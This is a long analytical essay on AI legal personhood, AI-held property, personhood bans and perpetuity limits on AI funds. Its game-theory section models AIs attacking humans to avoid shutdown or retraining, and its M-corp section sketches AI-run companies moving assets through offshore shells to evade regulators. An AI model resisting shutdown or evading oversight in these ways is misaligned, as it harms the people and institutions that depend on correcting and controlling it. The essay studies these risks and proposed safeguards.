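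The proposal doesn't require the owner to take dividends or cap what the A-corp may own. An A-corp that earned 10% a year and paid out half would still double in size about every 14 years. Arbel and colleagues mention size limits only as something voters might choose later, such as licences that let an A-corp grow as it builds a record of trustworthiness. An owner could try to avoid such a limit by forming many A-corps, but registration and capital requirements would make that more expensive, and a registry of owners would let officials add up one person's holdings.

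Human ownership also doesn't guarantee that a human benefits. The founder's old friend could own the A-corp as trustee of a purpose trust for the AI system's upkeep. The registry would show a human name, but the friend would have no right to spend the money on herself. Preventing this would require a rule about who benefits from an A-corp as well as who owns it.

### Property as a reason to keep the peace

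Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and consider AIs that hold property for themselves. They would also let AIs make contracts and sue over injuries. Their argument concerns AIs that plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and are powerful enough to do serious damage but not certain to win a war. For simplicity, they treat humans and AIs as two players in a game.

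The argument begins with current law, under which an AI's owner may shut it down or retrain it. An AI with different goals has a reason to resist, its owner knows this, and each side has to decide whether to disable the other permanently or leave it alone. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these illustrative values:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
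| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The values are invented, but their order depends on the assumptions that the winner gains the loser's resources, war destroys a lot, and it is better to strike than to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game might be different. For example, each side might prefer peace as long as it trusts the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

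They then rule out some obvious remedies. Threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted helps AIs only at humans' expense. In the model, AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work. Humans could also repeal the right later. If the two sides signed a peace treaty and one of them broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

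A court can, however, enforce small trades, such as a company giving an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 that a surprise attack would bring. This works only if AIs can own property, since otherwise their owners could take whatever the AIs earned.

Trade also has to stay worthwhile when AIs are better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the idea that it can be worth hiring someone slower than you if your own time is valuable enough. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But Salib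 and Goldstein concede that if the AI is short of electricity, which people do need, its best move may be to take the power supply and let people starve.

### How strong the case for trade is

Decent evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time. In another study, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and these people became more likely to vote for peace. Nobody has tested whether AIs respond the same way. Unlike the groups in these studies, AIs might also be able to copy themselves or replace the other side's labour.

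The mathematics is weaker than it looks because the model ignores discounting, or valuing later gains less than earlier ones. If a player discounts heavily enough, no number of trades is sufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. That allows a discount rate of up to about 20% a year with one trade a day, but less than 1% a year with one trade a month.

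Distrust has the same effect as impatience. If an AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that humans will attack before the next trade, an endless series of trades is worth at most about 3,000 to it, and attacking first looks better. This doesn't refute the argument, because actual trades might be worth far more, relative to what an attacker could seize, than the model assumes. But it means peace depends on the size of the gains and on mutual trust, however many trades the two sides make.

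The model also keeps the reward for attacking fixed at 5,000, even though years of trade would leave both sides with more to steal. An AI might also use its earnings to become strong enough to win with few losses. To address that last risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence. They would also have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. These rules would restrict how AIs use their wealth without limiting how much they hold.

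The A-corp fits awkwardly with this argument because its human owner can take everything the AIs earn. Salib and Goldstein object that, under current law, an owner can promise to share the proceeds with an AI and then break the promise. A salary inside an A-corp has the same weakness, because an AI with no legal identity outside the company could not sue for its pay, and the company would have to sue its own owner. Some owners, though not all, would keep their word to get better work from their AIs.

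AIs that owned their earnings outright would have more to lose from a war, and so more reason to cooperate, than AIs whose earnings belonged to humans. But no human would then have a claim to the money.

### Losing power without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers pay workers because they need labour, companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AIs did the work and held much of the wealth, these institutions would need people less. Economic power could then buy political influence, which would make the change harder to reverse.

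In Kulveit's account, people could lose power through thousands of trades that each left both parties better off. Salib and Goldstein's model, in which players can attack, trade or cheat on a trade, would not capture this loss because it doesn't require an AI to attack anyone.

AI property is only part of the problem, because most workers could lose their bargaining power even if humans owned every AI. Under human ownership, profits would still go to people, who could spend them and use them to lobby. But human ownership would not restore demand for human labour, and there might be few owners.

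The best evidence for the argument comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments that don't have to tax their citizens are often less responsive to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests strong institutions can survive, at least for some decades, when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. The claims that AI wealth would overwhelm such institutions everywhere, or that people could not recover their power afterward, are conjecture.

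Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry by arguing that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, quite possibly to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone as a basic income. They add that heavy taxes might discourage AIs less than humans, because AIs may have no use for leisure. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical industries.

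This is a good answer to the charge that A-corps would worsen inequality, but a poor answer to Kulveit, because it assumes that governments will keep doing what voters want. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. For the same reason, a government that depended on A-corps would be reluctant to tax them heavily.

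### Dissolving a company that people depend on

Because a state can dissolve the companies it creates, Alexander and Simon argue that companies run by AI already have an off-switch.

Their paper is mainly about a harder case, in which the law recognises an AI as a natural person with rights like a human's. Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman and others have warned that such rights could make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer that the reversible pause they prefer would restrict a system's liberty without ending its existence. The law already restricts people's liberty for public safety, through quarantine and pre-trial detention, if officials follow fair procedures. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon would recognise only AIs that met demanding criteria, such as moral reasoning, a persistent identity and the ability to keep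 promises. They don't think current systems qualify.

They are right that states can dissolve companies, and that a state has only some discretion in doing so and must follow the law. But dissolving a company does not switch off its software. The servers and weights still exist, and whoever winds up the company has to sell them or hand them to the owner, who might start again under a new name. Dissolution also does not affect money in a crypto wallet outside any company.

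The bigger obstacle to dissolving a large company is that people may need it. Suppose an A-corp runs the scheduling and payments for a third of a country's hospitals. If the government dissolved it, the hospitals would need a replacement by the next day. The AIs running it could work this out, so the threat of dissolution would not deter them much. Governments faced a similar problem in 2008, when they rescued several large banks because letting them fail seemed worse.

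Replacing the management would usually be better. A court could take the master key away from the AI and give it to a receiver, who would keep the services running while looking for another manager. The registry would make this fairly quick, because banks would stop accepting the old key. The replacement would fail if nobody else knew how to run the system. American regulators make the largest banks plan for their orderly failure, and a law on A-corps could likewise require essential ones to keep a tested substitute ready.

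The state's power to dissolve an A-corp is therefore most useful while the company is small. This is a decent argument for limiting A-corps' size early, even if none has yet done anything wrong.

### Secure funds for a digital mind

If a future AI system could suffer or value its own survival, losing its funding would matter to the system as well as to its owner. A person who runs out of money still has a body and may get help, but a host can switch off an AI that cannot pay for hosting. Such a system would have an interest in money that its host, its owner and its founder's heirs could not take away.

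Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI person's right to continued existence might include access to the energy it needs, though they don't commit to this. A developer's promise gives less security. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases for at least as long as the company exists, which leaves open what happens if it closes.

Salib and Goldstein think property could serve AIs' welfare better than a list of protections. Scientists disagree about what makes something conscious, and people may not know what is good for an AI, but an AI with money could choose for itself. They also point out that people tolerate factory farming even though animals can suffer, so an AI that relied on human generosity would be in a weak position.

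That is a serious argument for some kind of protected fund, if such minds ever exist. An A-corp would not provide one, because the owner could close the company and keep the money. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Alexander and Simon quote, says corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". A purpose trust with an active enforcer would protect the system better.

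How much money the system needs depends on whether it has to keep running. If a pause does no lasting harm, as Alexander and Simon argue, it needs only enough to pay for storage. Suppose secure storage with backups costs $1,000 a year and hosting a running system costs $300,000 a year. At a 5% return after inflation, $20,000 would pay for storage forever, while hosting would require about $6 million. The founder's $10 million could therefore keep 500 systems in storage or one system running.

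A system kept permanently in storage would not have much of a life, so a fair provision would probably include some running time and a reserve in case prices rose. Its interest in secure funds justifies having enough to cover its needs, but not a fund that grows for centuries after those needs are met. Copies would also need their own rule, as they do in a purpose trust.

A protected fund would also make it easier to dissolve a dangerous company humanely. If an AI person depended on a company's assets, closing the company could take away the AI's means of survival. The court could first move enough money into a separate trust to store the AI's weights, then close the company.

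## Bans on AI personhood and the demand for an accountable human

Four American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, and lawmakers in eight more have considered it, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of the first full survey of such bills. These laws would stop a court from treating an AI system as the owner of the founder's $10 million, but they have much less effect on a trust or company that holds the money for the system. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want a rule requiring every company to have a human being in real control of it instead.

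### The four laws in force

Idaho was the first state to ban AI personhood, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. The statute (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023) provides that AI, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". It also preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022.

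North Dakota followed in 2023. An early version of its bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, except those that already existed. The version that passed, *House Bill No. 1361*, only changes the definition of "person", which can be an individual, an organisation or a government body, but not AI. Liebman points out that this isn't strictly a ban, because it only governs how courts read the word "person" in the state's statutes.

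Utah's 2024 law is the strictest of the four. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. These entities include courts, the legislature and agencies that make rules or decide cases, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026). The law defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of a person "other than an individual", so Utah's courts cannot give an AI system the narrower status of a company either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

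Tennessee joined them in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. The new law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. The new definition would prevent such appointments only where another Tennessee statute requires the chief executive to be a person.

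These bans change little today, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills it examined has an expiry date, and suggests that legislatures should have to renew such laws after ten years. Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies, by contrast, would expire after three years.

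### Bills that would also bar AI managers and owners

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes much further. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marriage, company office and property. The Ohio Legislature's text would forbid an AI system to serve as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It also provides that AI systems shall not be recognised as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including financial accounts. Whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system would be treated as the owner of any assets associated with it.

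The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. A Missouri House bill has nearly the same clauses on company office and property. According to AI Frontiers, Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959, which got a committee hearing in February 2026, also had similar clauses.

Other bills stay closer to the laws already in force. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have considered Utah's list of eleven categories. The Washington bill was its sponsor's response to a vote three months earlier, when Everett voters gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to deny AI personhood, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told HPPR that some of the ideas might return (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

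This history helps explain why the laws in force overlook companies. The laws' sponsors were mostly thinking of rivers and animals, and nobody wanted to abolish ordinary corporations. The sponsor of Utah's bill said it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but corporations in Utah are still legal persons.

### Three vehicles under each kind of wording

The table shows how each kind of wording would apply to a purpose trust with a human trustee, an LLC with no members, and an ordinary company that has human shareholders but lets software run the business. No court seems to have decided any of these cases, so the entries are interpretations of the texts.

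| Wording | Purpose trust | Zero-member LLC | Ordinary company run by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personhood for AI (Idaho, Utah) | Not caught | Probably not caught | Not caught |
| "Person" excludes AI (North Dakota, Tennessee) | Not caught | Not caught | Caught only if another statute requires a manager to be a "person" |
| No AI in company office (Ohio and Missouri bills) | Not caught | Probably caught | Caught if the software holds the post, but not if a human holds it and obeys the software |
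| No AI as owner of property (Ohio and Missouri bills) | Not caught | Probably not caught, because the LLC is the owner | Not caught |

The trust escapes every version of the ban because the trustee owns the money and the AI system claims no rights. A ban could even prolong such a trust. Suppose the founder tells the trustee to hand over the capital if the law ever recognises the system as a person. While a ban with no expiry date is in force, that condition cannot be met, so the trustee keeps holding and investing the fund. Idaho no longer has the rule against perpetuities to end the wait, although a separate time limit on purpose trusts might.

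The zero-member LLC is a harder case. North Dakota's definition of "organization" includes a limited liability company and "any legal or commercial entity", according to Counsel Stack, so the statute that excludes AI from personhood confirms that an LLC is a person. Somebody in Utah could fairly argue that a company containing only software is an AI system under another name. But Bayern's method depends on the LLC being a separate legal person that merely follows the software's output, and a court that took the statute literally would probably accept that distinction.

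The saving clause in Idaho's law could protect either every kind of entity that the state recognised before July 2022 or only the particular companies that existed then. On the second reading, a new LLC has no special protection, though a challenger would still have to show that the LLC is itself an AI system. Liebman notes that another scholar, Linda Halsey, wants Idaho to repeal the AI part of the law because that part conflicts with the legal personality of corporations that AI operates.

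Ohio's bill would probably void a clause in an operating agreement that made the company do whatever the software directed, even if the founder avoided calling the software a manager, because the bill also covers a "similar role." A company with no members would then have nobody to run it, and a court would presumably have to appoint someone to manage it or close it. An ordinary company could avoid this by appointing a human manager who approved everything the software proposed.

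The property clause would matter most for a crypto wallet held outside any company. It would make the founder or the system's operator the legal owner, much as Fagan's rule of accession would, but it would not give either of them the wallet's private key.

### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, warned that corporate law already offered AI systems a route to legal personhood. Hoel and Aguirre call a company run by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, summarises their worry that M-corps would have a company's rights but escape much of the accountability, because a court can at most fine or dissolve an M-corp and cannot imprison anybody for what it does.

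In their main scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group goes to court and moves any assets the regulator could reach to existing and newly formed sister companies. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker on a computer network pretends to be many users, except that here each false identity is a registered company with the right to sue.

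The transfers also weaken fines. Suppose an M-corp earns $2 million by breaking a rule and has a one in five chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 million to make this unprofitable on average. But if the M-corp keeps only $1 million and its sister companies hold the rest, a regulator who can reach only the M-corp can collect no more than $1 million. The expected fine is then at most $200,000, which leaves an expected gain of at least $1.8 million across the companies. A human manager making the same decision would also have to consider the risk of prison.

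Intent would also be hard to prove. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees meant to do, and the evidence of an M-corp's intentions might be spread across reasoning logs containing millions or billions of documents. Those logs could also become harder to interpret, because some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Delaware's draft bill would partly address the problem by presuming that an AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

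Hoel and Aguirre are right that the four laws in force would not cover an M-corp, because it would just be a company that used software to run itself. But the Ohio and Missouri bills would void the software's appointment as manager.

The scenario is conjecture. Courts can already undo transfers that a debtor makes to avoid paying, and they can sometimes treat several companies under common control as one. Human fraudsters also use chains of shell companies. The speed would be new, because a court may need months to trace a transfer, while LoPucki found that Delaware would form a company within an hour. The loss of deterrence is also easy to exaggerate, since human executives rarely go to prison for many kinds of regulatory offence.

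### A human in real control

Hoel and Aguirre would not let a company form or do business in a jurisdiction unless some identifiable person had real control of it and answered for its conduct. They also propose:

- a national registry that gives each AI agent an ID, like a car's licence plate, and ties it to a human supervisor
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read
- more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm
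- updated international standards on money laundering that could cut M-corps off from banks.

"Real control" needs a definition, or a company could satisfy the rule with a name on a form. Australian law offers a starting point in its definition of a company "officer", which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites. The definition covers directors and anybody else who takes part in the company's decisions or can significantly affect its financial standing, whatever their title. This test works well for finding a human who is hiding behind a company, but an M-corp may have no such human. A rule for M-corps would therefore have to make it illegal for a company to have nobody who meets the test. A sensible test might be whether the human could stop a payment, replace the software and read the accounts.

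The human representative in Delaware's draft would probably fail such a test, because the draft requires that person only to represent the company's owner. An LLC's manager would probably fail too if the LLC's agreement required her to follow the software's directions.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But the victim still needs a defendant who can pay. If the founder who set up a zero-member LLC has died, the victim may be able to sue only the company and perhaps the model's developer.

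*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) raises the related concern that a firm could hand its riskiest decisions to an AI entity and let that entity fail if they went wrong. (Brakel wrote for the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works.) Ohio's bill would let a victim sue a parent company that deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. If one person could sign for a group of 3,000 companies for a total fee of $50,000, the rule would cost the group almost nothing. If the law let each person answer for only ten companies, the group would need 300 people, who would cost $15 million a year at $50,000 each. Personal liability would raise the price further, but a poor or reckless person might still accept the role and could not pay much compensation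 afterward.

Even an honest human may have little control in practice. If software makes thousands of decisions an hour, its supervisor must either approve them in bulk or slow the business down. It is more realistic for a supervisor to stop everything than to check every decision, although they would hesitate to stop everything if customers depended on the company.

Companies chartered abroad are the other problem that Hoel and Aguirre leave open. Marshall Islands law would normally govern who may manage a company formed there, so an American state might struggle to impose its own rule on one. The state could more easily bar the company from doing business within its borders. Banks offer stronger control, because a company needs an account almost anywhere it trades in ordinary money. A company could avoid both controls by holding only cryptocurrency and renting servers in a tolerant country.

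### Replies from those who favour AI-run companies

Some supporters accept the need for an identifiable human but not for human control. In an A-corp, AIs run the business without continuous oversight, and Arbel and colleagues rely on the human owner to answer for it. Hoel and Aguirre's rule would require a human who could also direct it. The choice depends on whether the human is expected to provide compensation or prevent harm. An owner's $10 million investment, for example, gives victims something to claim. Only a person with real control can stop the harm before it happens, but exercising that control may sacrifice much of the speed and low cost of an AI-run company.

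AI Frontiers adds that a court might deter an AI agent directly by threatening the money and computing power it needs, and that denying all legal status to AI could make this harder. The argument is plausible for an agent that plans ahead, but the threat fails if the agent can move its assets faster than the court can act, as in the Marshall Islands scenario. AI Frontiers accepts that the effect on AI behaviour is uncertain and notes that AI-run companies might soon provide evidence.

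In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) treats legal personhood as a practical instrument and reports a pilot under development that uses limited companies in the European Union. The pilot may not test a company without humans, because a German GmbH, for example, must have a human director.

*Legal Personhood*, a series of online essays, proposes a three-part test instead of a flat ban. A court would ask whether the AI system could understand and exercise a right, whether it could keep the duties that come with that right, and whether the authorities could impose consequences if it didn't. A system confined to one server might qualify for fairly broad rights, but could lose some of them if it became able to spread across a network where nobody could restrain it. One reader objected that it is unclear whether the "person" would be the weights, a particular server or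 a single session. The reply was that courts would need a technical way to tell systems apart, and that systems they couldn't tell apart would get few rights or none.

That condition is better targeted than a ban on personhood because it addresses the feature that makes M-corps worrying. But it would be hard to apply, because a court would have to predict whether a system could escape. Voters may also be less receptive to such distinctions. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

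### What the rule would do about accumulation

If a large fund had an accountable human, the tax authority would know whom to contact, a court could order that person to freeze an account, and a regulator could question them. If the human truly controlled the company, they could also decide that it had enough money and start paying some out.

They might have little reason to do so. Someone who earns a fee for as long as the company exists will usually want it to last, and a fee based on its assets would reward them for letting it grow. Being accountable for the money also does not make a person its residual claimant. The founder's Delaware purpose trust had a bank to manage it and an old friend to enforce it, yet it could grow from $10 million to about $532 million in a century before tax and fees. Naming an officer of the bank as the accountable human would not change that figure.

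The registry could do more, because it might reveal a group of companies' total holdings. If 3,000 M-corps have $5 million each, a cap of $10 million per company affects none of them, although together they have $15 billion. Adding up the holdings of companies that share an accountable human would help only if that person was not a stand-in. If the companies were split evenly among 300 stand-ins, each person would appear to control $50 million. Officials would also need to know which agents were copies of one another or worked toward the same goals, and they couldn't learn that from a licence plate for each agent unless somebody recorded the copying.

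The rule does not limit what a company may own, set a date by which it must close or make it pay out its income. When the accountable human dies or resigns, the company can appoint another, and the money can keep growing under any number of successors.

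## Whether a perpetuity limit could cap what AI systems hold

Having an accountable human does not stop a fund from growing, so some lawyers want to bring back an older limit, the rule against perpetuities. In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) warns that AI systems acting for dead people could create a new kind of perpetuity, and urges reconsidering the rule's repeal. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American judges, had already called the spread of perpetual trusts ill advised, as Waggoner reported in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (2010). But restoring the rule would do little to limit what AI systems hold, because most of the legal vehicles fall outside it.

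### The vehicles side by side

The table assumes that the founder wants her AI system to keep running and, where the law allows, retains nothing for herself. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the table and the calculations after it are original analysis except where a source is cited.

| Vehicle | Who controls the assets? | Who can enforce the limits? | Who receives what is left? | When must it end? |
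|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation trust | Trustee | Future recipients, and relatives who want the money sooner | Named people or their descendants | At common law, accumulation stops when the perpetuities period ends |
| Dynasty trust | Trustee | Beneficiaries | Later descendants | Never in South Dakota, after 90 to 1,000 years in many other states |
| Purpose trust | Trustee | Enforcer | Whoever the terms name, or the founder's heirs | Enforcement stops after 21 years in Minnesota, never in Delaware |
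| Zero-member LLC | Software | Nobody inside it | Possibly nobody | No fixed date, if courts accept it at all |
| LLC owned by a purpose trust | Software | Trustee and enforcer | Trustee, for the trust's purpose | No fixed date |
| Ordinary company run by AI (M-corp) | Software | Shareholders | Shareholders | No fixed date |
| Crypto wallet outside any entity | Whoever has the key | In practice, nobody | Whoever gets the key | Never |
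| Delaware's AIC | AI manager, which the member can retrain | Member, creditors and state officials | Member | When it has no member |
| Argentina's DAO company | Software and token holders, with human administrators | Token holders and regulators | Presumably the token holders | When its main program fails for good |
| A-corp | AIs that hold its key | Human owner and courts | Human owner | No fixed date |

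None of these vehicles has a fixed limit on how much it may hold. The closest rule is section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, which lets a court release money that a purpose trust does not need.

### What the rule against perpetuities reaches

The rule against perpetuities applies to contingent interests, so it matters most for family trusts. Even there, it restrained Thellusson very little, whose will complied with the rule and ran for 59 years. Most American states have since abolished the rule for dynasty trusts, extended its period or let settlors opt out.

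In a purpose trust, the rule against perpetuities can void a gift of whatever remains when the AI system shuts down. It doesn't limit how long the trust can fund the system's upkeep, because a purpose has no interest that could vest. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities*, a Canadian article, explains that a separate rule limits how long noncharitable purpose trusts can last. Delaware has no such limit, so restoring the rule against perpetuities there would still let the founder's trust run forever.

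Companies are even further outside the rule's reach. An LLC, an AIC or an A-corp could own $10 billion for a thousand years without creating a contingent interest. If a trust held the company's shares, the rule might void someone's future claim to those shares, but the company would carry on as before.

Breaking the rule might make no practical difference if the assets are in a crypto wallet. Suppose the founder programs a smart contract to pay her descendants in 300 years. A court might hold their claim void, but the program would still pay them.

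These gaps follow from the rule's original purpose. According to *Charities and the rule against perpetuities*, the judges who developed it worried mainly about land. If A owns a field that will pass to B on some uncertain event, few buyers will pay A a decent price for it. Most trustees today can sell what they hold, so property stays on the market even when nobody knows who will eventually get the money. An AI fund that trades shares every day does not tie up property in the way that worried those judges.

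The article also gives a newer justification that suits AI funds better. If one generation could limit all later ones to an income for life, those later generations could not decide where the capital went. A perpetual fund for an AI system restricts them further, because they don't receive even the income.

Once the perpetuities period ends, the beneficiaries of a family trust can together demand the capital, at least in places that follow the English case *Saunders v Vautier*. This effect of the rule would be worth copying. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could demand the capital, but a new rule could require every fund for an AI system to give identified people that power by a certain date.

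### Could an AI system be a measuring life?

A measuring life has to be human. Courts have ruled out corporations, animals and plants, according to *Charities and the rule against perpetuities*. Corporations are excluded even though they are legal persons, so recognising an AI system as a legal person would not be enough to make it a measuring life, and a legislature would have to change the rule.

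If an AI system could be the measuring life, the perpetuities period would last as long as the system did. A gift to the founder's descendants alive when the system shuts down would be valid from the first day, because their interest would vest when that "life" ended.

The trustee would also control the length of that period. Unlike a human measuring life, which must end, an AI system can run for as long as someone pays its operating costs, and this trustee has $10 million and instructions to pay them.

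Pausing the system would make the period even cheaper to extend. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), fiction written as a technical standard from 2035, starts from the idea that an AI agent on a blockchain "has no concept of death." If a paused system counted as alive, the trustee could extend the period indefinitely by storing its weights for perhaps $1,000 a year. A week of maintenance would start the final 21 years if a pause counted as death, and a court would have to decide whether restarting the system stopped the 21 years from running.

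Copying makes it hard to use an AI system as a measuring life. A child born after the trust begins cannot be one, but a copy made after that date may be identical to a system that can. If later copies count, the trustee can keep extending the perpetuity period by making more. If they don't, the measuring life might end whenever the hosting company moves the system to a new machine, because the move creates a new copy.

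It would also be hard to prove that the last copy of a model no longer existed. In *Re Moore*, a court refused to let a man use everybody alive at his death as measuring lives. The Canadian article cites the case for the principle that the group must not be too broad to administer. A model whose weights anyone can download raises the same difficulty.

It may be unclear what the "life" belongs to. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes an agent as a script that repeatedly calls a language model. One script can call several models, and several scripts with different memories can call the same model. If the trustee replaced the model but kept the script and the memories, lawyers could argue about whether the measuring life had died.

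Lawyers can already make a perpetuity period based on human lives very long by using a royal lives clause, which makes a monarch's living descendants the measuring lives. A large royal family will probably include somebody who lives to a very old age, and the deaths are easy to check. Courts have upheld these clauses but warned against using them.

The royal descendants used as measuring lives will almost certainly all be dead within about 120 years, and a trustee cannot add to the group later, because its members must have been alive when the trust took effect. An AI measuring life would have neither limit. A founder who wanted the trust to last only a century or so would not need an AI, because royal babies could serve as the measuring lives.

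### Why a fixed term may be too slow

A legislature could avoid these puzzles by counting from the day the fund began. It might, for example, require any fund for an AI system to pass to human beings or the state after 21 or 90 years. The table shows how much a fund would grow over such periods if it spent nothing and paid no tax. It includes 125 years because that is England's current period for family trusts.

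| Growth each year | After 21 years | After 90 years | After 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times | 81 times | 445 times |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 5,300 times | 149,000 times |
| 30% | 247 times | 18 billion times | 175 trillion times |

At 5% a year, the founder's $10 million grows to $28 million in 21 years, which poses little threat. At 30%, it grows to about $2.5 billion before the perpetuity limit takes effect.

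The larger figures in the bottom row are impossible. In an economy with $100 trillion of wealth that grows at 2% a year, a $10 million fund growing at 30% would own everything after about 66 years. Its growth would slow long before that, as it ran out of good investments and its own purchases pushed up prices. Such growth would be even harder to sustain for a fund that owned AI hardware. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, so the fund would have to earn that much to maintain its value.

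A fund could earn 30% a year for longer if the whole economy grew almost as fast. Trammell expects returns far above 5% once machines can do all the work. But if the economy grew at 28%, the fund's share of the economy would rise only about 1.4 times in 21 years. That share depends more on the gap between the two growth rates than on the fund's return, and a fixed term of years does not adjust for either.

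A short burst of fast growth could make a term useless. If the fund earned 30% for ten years and 5% for the next eleven, it would reach about $236 million. A five-year term would end the fund before it grew that large, but it would also end every modest fund that was doing no harm.

A trustee could also avoid a fixed term by moving the fund's money into a new legal entity. Suppose all AI trusts must give their capital to the state after 21 years. After 20 years of growth at 5% a year, the founder's trust has about $26.5 million. The trustee then pays $26 million to a new LLC for a century of hosting, leaving about $500,000 for the state.

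Charities have long been able to pass property on in a similar way. In *Christ's Hospital v Grainger*, which the Canadian article discusses, a will gave property to the corporation of Reading for charity. If Reading neglected its duties for a year, the property was to go to the corporation of London for a different charity. Reading did neglect them about two hundred years later, and the court allowed the transfer because the property was no more tied up with London than it had been with Reading. A noncharitable trust for an AI system would not get the exemption for charities, but it wouldn't need one if it moved the money before its term ended.

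The obvious remedy is to count a new vehicle's perpetuity period from the start of the fund that financed it. Perpetuities law already does something like this. If a settlor lets somebody choose among a limited group of recipients, the period normally runs from the creation of the original trust, not from the later choice.

Tracing the old fund's money gets harder once the new vehicle has its own business. If an LLC receives $1 million from an old fund and then earns $50 million from customers, somebody has to decide how much of the $51 million counts as the old fund's money. The AI system could also copy itself into a company that took no money from the fund, and let the old fund expire.

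### Limits on income, payouts and size

Other limits would apply while the fund was growing. The table compares their effects on the founder's $10 million over 21 years, before any spending on upkeep. It assumes that the fund's whole return is income and that the 5% payout is calculated on the fund's value at the start of each year.

| Limit | Fund after 21 years at 5% | Fund after 21 years at 30% | Easiest way round it |
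|---|---|---|---|
| 21-year term | $28 million on the last day | $2.5 billion on the last day | Move the money early |
| Ban on accumulation | $10 million | $10 million | Buy assets that pay no income |
| 5% yearly payout | $10 million | $1.1 billion | Pay another AI vehicle |
| Cap of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | Create more vehicles |
| Human residual claimant | Depends on what the person takes out | Depends on what the person takes out | Appoint a stand-in |

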